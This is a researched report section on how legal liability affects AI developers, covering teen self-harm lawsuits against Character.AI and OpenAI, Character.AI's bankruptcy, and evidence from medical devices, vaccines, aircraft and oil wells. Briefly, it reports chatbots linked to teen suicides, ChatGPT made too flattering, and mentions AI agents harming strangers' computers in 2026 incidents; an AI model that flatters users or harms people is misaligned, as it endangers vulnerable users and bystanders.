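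### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

The clearest test so far comes from lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for suicides and self-harm among teenagers. The main defendants are OpenAI and Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI after her son's suicide |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a more restrictive model for teenagers |
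| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Three more families sue Character.AI; OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several cases; Kentucky sues Character.AI; OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |
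| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

Garcia was the first person to sue Character.AI over a death. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case, which made it more likely that the company would have to pay. On 15 September, families filed three more suits, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Six weeks later the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations by 25 November, and would limit their time on the app until then. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to the lawsuits and to growing pressure from lawmakers.

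The two causes are hard to separate. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* notes that, in the same week, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies in September. Bad publicity could also have persuaded the company to act. But the restriction couldn't remove the company's liability for earlier injuries, so any legal motive must have been to limit future claims.

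Character.AI first tried to make its chatbots safer for teenagers, then gave up most of that market a year after Garcia sued. The restriction therefore provides little evidence about whether liability leads developers to build better models. Its effect also depended on the company's ability to identify children. Garcia called the company's promise of age checks "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work. The Kentucky Attorney General complained that the change wasn't a complete ban and that the app had no effective way to keep out children under 13.

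Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant with close ties to the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle cases that included claims over the suicides of two teenagers (Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* dates the report to 7 January). According to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, the settlement covers Garcia's case and four related ones, and its terms are confidential. This secrecy weakens the lesson for other developers, which can't tell how much such injuries are likely to cost them. Kentucky sued Character.AI the next day, the first suit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

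### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Judging by its accounts, the main cause was the cost of running its models rather than lawsuits.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost around $4 million a month even without legal bills, marketing or other expenses. In August, it lost $8 million to $9 million in total. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, says the company admitted in its filings that the business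 was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Losing its teenage users doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company brought in $2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising in August 2026. That was its peak revenue, and it came ten months after the company announced the restriction, though revenue might have grown faster with the teenagers. The company reports about 12 million monthly users but doesn't say whether it counted them before or after the restriction, which took several months to introduce.

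Legal trouble probably hurt the company by scaring off investors. It was losing money every month, and Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators deterred people who might have covered the losses. Some of the legal trouble was unrelated to safety, since Disney had also demanded that the company stop using Disney characters. Rivals such as OpenAI faced similar suits and continued to raise money. Liability may therefore be most dangerous to developers that are already financially weak, whatever their safety record.

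Character.AI also stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted open-weight ones instead. The company gave the high price of computing as the reason, so this may not be an example of deployment costs slowing capability research. In August 2024, when Google hired its founders and two months before Garcia sued, the company had already announced that it would rely more on other companies' models.

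Character.ai's app may stay on the market despite the bankruptcy. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app and its models, at a little over $32 million. The buyer intends to keep the app running but won't receive the accounts of users under 18. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The sales still needed court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

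State attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). American bankruptcy courts can let a buyer take a company's assets free of most earlier claims, so people with unsettled claims against Character.AI may have to share whatever the old company has left with its other creditors. An investor who expected this would have less reason to insist on safety.

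### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded faster and did more to change how its model behaved. On the day the 16-year-old's parents sued, in August 2025, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It launched parental controls about a month later. In October it said that an updated model gave inadequate answers 65% to 80% less often in conversations about several kinds of mental health problem. OpenAI measured this itself, but a change to the model is the response that supporters of liability want.

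The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least accelerated the parental controls, but OpenAI had already begun making ChatGPT safer. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. In early August, three weeks before the suit, it added reminders to take breaks and said it was improving the model's ability to recognize distress. The earlier cases against Character.AI could have prompted these changes, but so could complaints from users. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which began between the lawsuit and the launch of the parental controls, could also have accelerated the controls.

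OpenAI also treated adults and children differently. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health and would relax some limits for adults. Developers facing lawsuits may concentrate their precautions on the users whose injuries are most likely to lead to a successful claim. That is sensible if those users face the greatest danger, but it could leave other users with fewer protections, and it doesn't address risks that don't depend on a user's age.

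### Products withheld from Europe

Europe provides evidence about developers delaying or withdrawing systems, because its data protection and competition regulators could already impose large fines before the AI Act took effect.

| Product | What happened | Reason given | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | An order from Italy's data protection authority | Very little, since the order required OpenAI to act |
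| Google's chatbot Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator | Google was also adding European languages |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Released in September 2024 under a license that excluded companies based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation | Meta was campaigning for looser rules on training data |
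| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | Apple was fighting the law, and launched the features first in American English |

Only the first two cases clearly led to improvements. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI added an age question and a form for people who did not want the company to train models on their data. Ireland's regulator said Google had given users more information and control before Bard's European launch. These changes protected privacy but did little to stop either chatbot from giving dangerous answers.

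Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming models from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It was concerned about whether it could legally train on Europeans' posts, not about liability for accidents. It still planned to release the models in Britain, which had nearly the same data protection law, because it found the British regulator more predictable. This suggests uncertainty about a cost can matter as much as its size. Meta's announcement also fits the theory that it was putting pressure on European officials, so its stated reason isn't strong evidence of what it would have done if the decision had been private.

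None of the four delays shows a developer slowing its research. Meta finished training its models and released them elsewhere. Google and Apple offered their products in other countries while Europeans waited. A single market can therefore change where a developer sells a model, and sometimes how the product handles users' data, without much effect on what the developer builds next.

### Contracts, prices and silence

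Developers had begun to shift risk to customers before courts settled how much developers would owe, using clauses like OpenAI's cap on its liability to businesses. If Tsoy is right, such clauses make little difference when both companies understand the risk, because the customer will insist on a lower price or a safer model. They matter more if the customer can't judge how often the model fails. A teenager using a chatbot doesn't negotiate the terms and is in a much weaker position than a travel agency.

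Liability's effect on AI prices is hard to detect because the cost of supplying AI is falling so fast. A developer could cover its expected damages by cutting prices a little less than it otherwise would have, and outsiders would see only that AI had become cheaper.

Concealment is even harder to measure. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the long delays before OpenAI and Anthropic told some victims about the agent incidents of 2026, but ordinary disorganization may have too. Both companies eventually published accounts of the incidents, which gave future plaintiffs useful evidence. A developer that cared only about reducing its legal costs would have been less likely to publish them.

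## What happened when other industries faced these costs

Families began suing AI companies over deaths and injuries only in 2024, too recently to show how liability affects research. Economists have decades of data on medical devices, vaccines, small aircraft and oil wells. In those industries, liability seldom slowed research overall, but it sometimes led companies to stop selling a product or delayed new versions for years.

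### Research spending

In 1993 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers using mid-1980s data on their liability insurance costs. At low and moderate costs, companies that paid more for liability also spent more on research, mostly to improve their products rather than their factories. At the average cost, liability was associated with a 15% higher ratio of research spending to sales. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi explains that a company facing very large liability is often better off withdrawing a product or never launching it.

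The comparison doesn't prove that liability caused the extra research. Viscusi and Moore also found that industries with fast-changing technology pay more for liability relative to sales, so research may raise liability costs rather than the other way round. Viscusi is critical of product liability, partly because he thinks courts treat new dangers more harshly than familiar ones. He cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that limits on lawsuits in American states were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, between 1981 and 2000. But a manufacturer that sells one design nationwide has little reason to change it when a single state changes its law, so product design probably explains little of that result.

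Liability can also increase research by changing what customers want. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied states that capped what patients could win for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, a cap reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%, with most of the drop coming after five years, but did not reduce patenting of non-medical measuring instruments. They argue that doctors who fear malpractice suits buy equipment that makes accidents less likely, so inventors lose customers when a cap reduces that fear. The effect was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, than in dentistry. Caps had no clear effect on the most-cited patents, so the lost inventions may not have been the most valuable.

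### Lawsuits that delayed new devices

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits, totaling more than 215,000 cases. For each company and type of device, the study recorded whether the company applied to the Food and Drug Administration each year to have a new product approved or cleared. For the types of device that ended up in court, companies applied in 37% of the years without active litigation. During litigation, the figure fell by about two-fifths, to roughly 22%. Over a typical seven-year case, a company therefore applied in about one fewer year than it otherwise would have.

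Competitors selling the same type of device slowed about half as much as the defendants. The lawsuits did not slow the defendants' other products, even closely related ones. New applications recovered starting about the second year after the litigation ended. Companies kept patenting throughout, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety.

Some of the delay had little to do with making devices safer. Applications stayed low until the litigation ended, however long it lasted. A defendant that redesigns a device may give plaintiffs evidence that the old one was defective, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they worried about this.

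The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Users reported fewer problems with them, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reports. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so fewer reports might partly reflect fewer users.

They also had to check that the lawsuits caused the delay, since a bad product could attract lawsuits and lose its market at the same time. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling helped by shielding devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Lawsuits over those devices then fell compared with those over other high-risk devices. Estimates based on this change also show that litigation reduces the number of new products.

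### When a supplier leaves

DuPont won every lawsuit over jaw implants that went to trial, but it decided the risk wasn't worth it and stopped selling materials for permanent implants. It had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each jaw implant made by Vitek, which went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread implant failures. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. The cases took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, although it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. Other large suppliers also left the market after patients sued over silicone breast implants.

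Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that had not failed. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of suppliers contributed to the decline, not only patients' fear of implants. Patenting of the materials themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

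Galasso and Luo explain this with a model of a supplier that sells to a risky market and to a safe one that is θ times as large. In the risky market, the share of customers who buy at price p is 1 − p, and each sale brings an expected liability of l. The supplier's profit there is

(p − l) × (1 − p),

which is highest when the price is (1 + l) ÷ 2. With no liability, the price is 0.5 and half the customers buy. If l is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and 30% buy. Once l reaches 1, no price makes a sale worthwhile, so the supplier leaves. If the safe market is 19 times as large as the risky one, leaving costs the supplier only 5% of the profit it made before liability, and it has nearly as much reason to do research as before.

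In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where liability could have the same effect as it did on implants. A frontier developer resembles DuPont in selling a general-purpose product to many industries. If courts made it pay for the mistakes of medical startups that used its model, it might refuse to serve them and lose little of the income that pays for its research. The startups could probably replace a model more easily than pacemaker makers could replace a polymer, unless every developer faced the same liability.

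### Vaccine makers before and after 1986

In the 1980s, liability raised the price of vaccines and helped drive manufacturers out of the American market. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawsuits against three makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984. By 1986 only two companies still made that vaccine for the American market, and only one made the polio vaccine. Rising production costs and a small market had also helped drive companies out. The economist Richard Manning estimated that liability accounted for up to 90% of the price of the three-disease vaccine, according to *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009). Manning (1996) also estimated that by 1985 about a million fewer children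 were properly immunized because of the change in liability.

A 1986 law moved most vaccine injury claims to a federal compensation program funded by a tax on each dose. Kim and colleagues compared 25 types of vaccine between 1980 and 1995. Manufacturers produced more of the four types the law covered, but clinical trials, the last and most expensive stage of development, did not increase overall. In the same period, the government began paying for older people's hepatitis B and flu vaccinations. That raised production three to six times as much as the liability law did, and it also increased trials. Each policy covered only four types of vaccine, so a few unusual products could have strongly affected the results.

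Philipson and colleagues found that prices fell after the law took effect, with no evidence that vaccines became less safe. They argue that the FDA already required more testing than the fear of lawsuits would have produced, so liability raised prices without improving safety. This is a good argument for limiting liability where a strong regulator approves each product. It doesn't apply to American AI developers, who don't need approval to release a model.

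### Small aircraft and oil wells

American companies shipped almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production within three years. But high fuel prices and a glut of used planes had also hurt the industry, and sales never returned to their 1978 level.

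The 18-year limit also let economists measure how liability affected safety. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was exempt. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer expect a large payment after a crash. A business that deploys an AI agent might also supervise it more closely if it couldn't make the developer pay for any harm the agent caused. Bystanders, however, can do little to protect themselves from other people's agents.

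The best study of compulsory insurance is Judson Boomhower's 2019 paper on oil and gas producers in Texas. In the early 2000s the state began requiring producers to hold bonds of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells they had, to pay for cleaning up the wells if they went bankrupt or walked away. Boomhower used state records to compare producers before and after the requirement. Some of the smallest producers left the industry, and larger companies with better environmental records took over most of their production. The small producers that stayed pumped less and did less environmental damage. Large producers, which already had substantial assets to lose, changed little.

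Boomhower's result is strong evidence that insurance can make judgment-proof companies more careful. It is weaker evidence about the biggest AI developers, which resemble the large producers. The result may also apply less well to AI because the insurers in Texas knew roughly what it cost to plug a well.

### Costs before a product goes on sale

Galasso and Luo also cite research on the cost of getting a product approved. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective, not just safe, had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. The number fell by more than half after the law passed, but it had begun to fall earlier and also fell in some other countries, so the law probably explains only part of the decline.

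Parker Rogers reached a similar conclusion about devices in 2023, with a better comparison. The FDA had relaxed its requirements for some types of device but not others. Companies, especially small or inexperienced ones, then developed more new technology of the deregulated types. Serious injuries did not measurably increase, and for some types problems became less common. Rogers suggests that companies became more careful because lighter regulation exposed them to more lawsuits. Approval and liability can therefore partly replace each other, and a safe harbour that removes liability in return for approval could reduce safety if the approval is weak.

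Approval may also delay the leader more than its followers. Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to offer a new kind of medical device waited about a third longer for approval than the next company did. A regulator learning how to assess a new kind of AI model might also take longer to approve the first developer's model than later ones.

European privacy law had a larger effect on mobile apps. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many app makers are tiny, so even modest legal work can cost more than an app earns. Other changes in the store around the same time could explain some of the fall, and the number of lost apps doesn't measure how much the law improved privacy.

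### What drove companies out

The table compares the size of the cost with how companies responded.

| Case | Size of the cost | Who faced it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers in the 1980s | Low to moderate relative to sales | Large companies | More research |
| Device lawsuits | About 900 new cases a year over one type of device | Large companies with many products | Delayed new devices, then sold safer ones |
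| Implant materials | More than $40 million, against a few thousand dollars of sales | Large suppliers with other customers | Left, but continued their own research |
| Three-disease vaccine | Up to 90% of the price | Makers of a low-priced product | Raised prices, and some left |
| Texas oil and gas | Bonds of $25,000 to $250,000 | Small producers | The smallest left and the others did less damage |
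| European apps | Legal and technical work for each app | Mostly small developers | Withdrew apps and launched fewer |

Whether a company left a market depended less on its wealth than on how the cost compared with what it earned there. DuPont left even though it could easily afford the $40 million. Device makers stayed because their products earned enough to be worth fixing and because they had time to fix them.

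Uncertainty probably made companies more likely to leave. A supplier that can predict its liability can add it to the price, but DuPont's competitors couldn't predict which implant would fail next. Punitive damages are especially hard to predict. Viscusi counted 100 American awards of at least $100 million by 2008. Florida's courts later threw out the largest, a $145 billion award against tobacco companies. If juries misjudged, awards as large as those Weil proposes would also drive out models that were worth releasing.

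### How well the comparison fits AI

The leading AI developers are far from DuPont's position, judging by what their products earn. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was about 2% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. If AI companies behave like the manufacturers of the 1980s, liability on that scale is more likely to increase their research than to reduce it. A single use of AI could still become unprofitable, as implants did for DuPont, and a small company could lose its whole business.

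AI products change much faster than medical ones. A seven-year lawsuit that began in late 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, would only now be ending. A developer could not leave its model unchanged for that long and still have customers, and OpenAI kept altering ChatGPT while families were suing the company. Lawsuits are therefore less likely to stop developers from changing AI products than they were to stop manufacturers from changing medical devices. But the malpractice caps took about five years to affect patents. If developers respond to liability that slowly, the models that prompted the lawsuits will be obsolete long before safer designs appear.

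Harm also has to be visible before anyone can sue over it. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some medical device makers report problems to a database hidden from the public, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while hidden ones did not. This strengthens the case for making AI developers disclose incidents that only their own logs record.

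In the cases these studies cover, most of the people hurt were patients or pilots using the product. A manufacturer with a dangerous product would have lost some of those customers even without lawsuits, so the extra safety in the device study may be partly due to worried doctors and patients. There is no similar pressure when an AI agent attacks a stranger's computer, because the stranger isn't a customer. The Texas wells are a closer comparison because the pollution harmed neighbors.

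None of these industries could have caused harm on the scale that people fear from AI. Courts can set damages for a failed hip implant, and a bond can cover the cost of an abandoned well. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think nuclear power is the closest parallel to AI, because both could do more harm than any industry could pay for. The studies of these industries are therefore better evidence about whether liability would reduce everyday accidents with AI than about whether it would prevent a catastrophe.

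The most important difference for capability growth is that an AI developer can use a model without selling it. A company that delays the release of a heart valve loses sales and has no other use for the product in the meantime. An AI developer that delays a release also loses sales, but it can still use the model in its research.

Lost sales could still matter more in AI than in medicine. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) found that policies to increase vaccination were associated with two and a half times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. Her earlier paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimated that each extra dollar of annual revenue from a vaccine was associated with 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in developing it. She found no increase in earlier-stage research. Anthropic spent about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing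 for purposes other than serving customers, mostly research. This average doesn't show what the company would cut if it lost a dollar of revenue, but it suggests that a cost large enough to reduce a developer's total sales could slow AI research more than the history of vaccines would imply.
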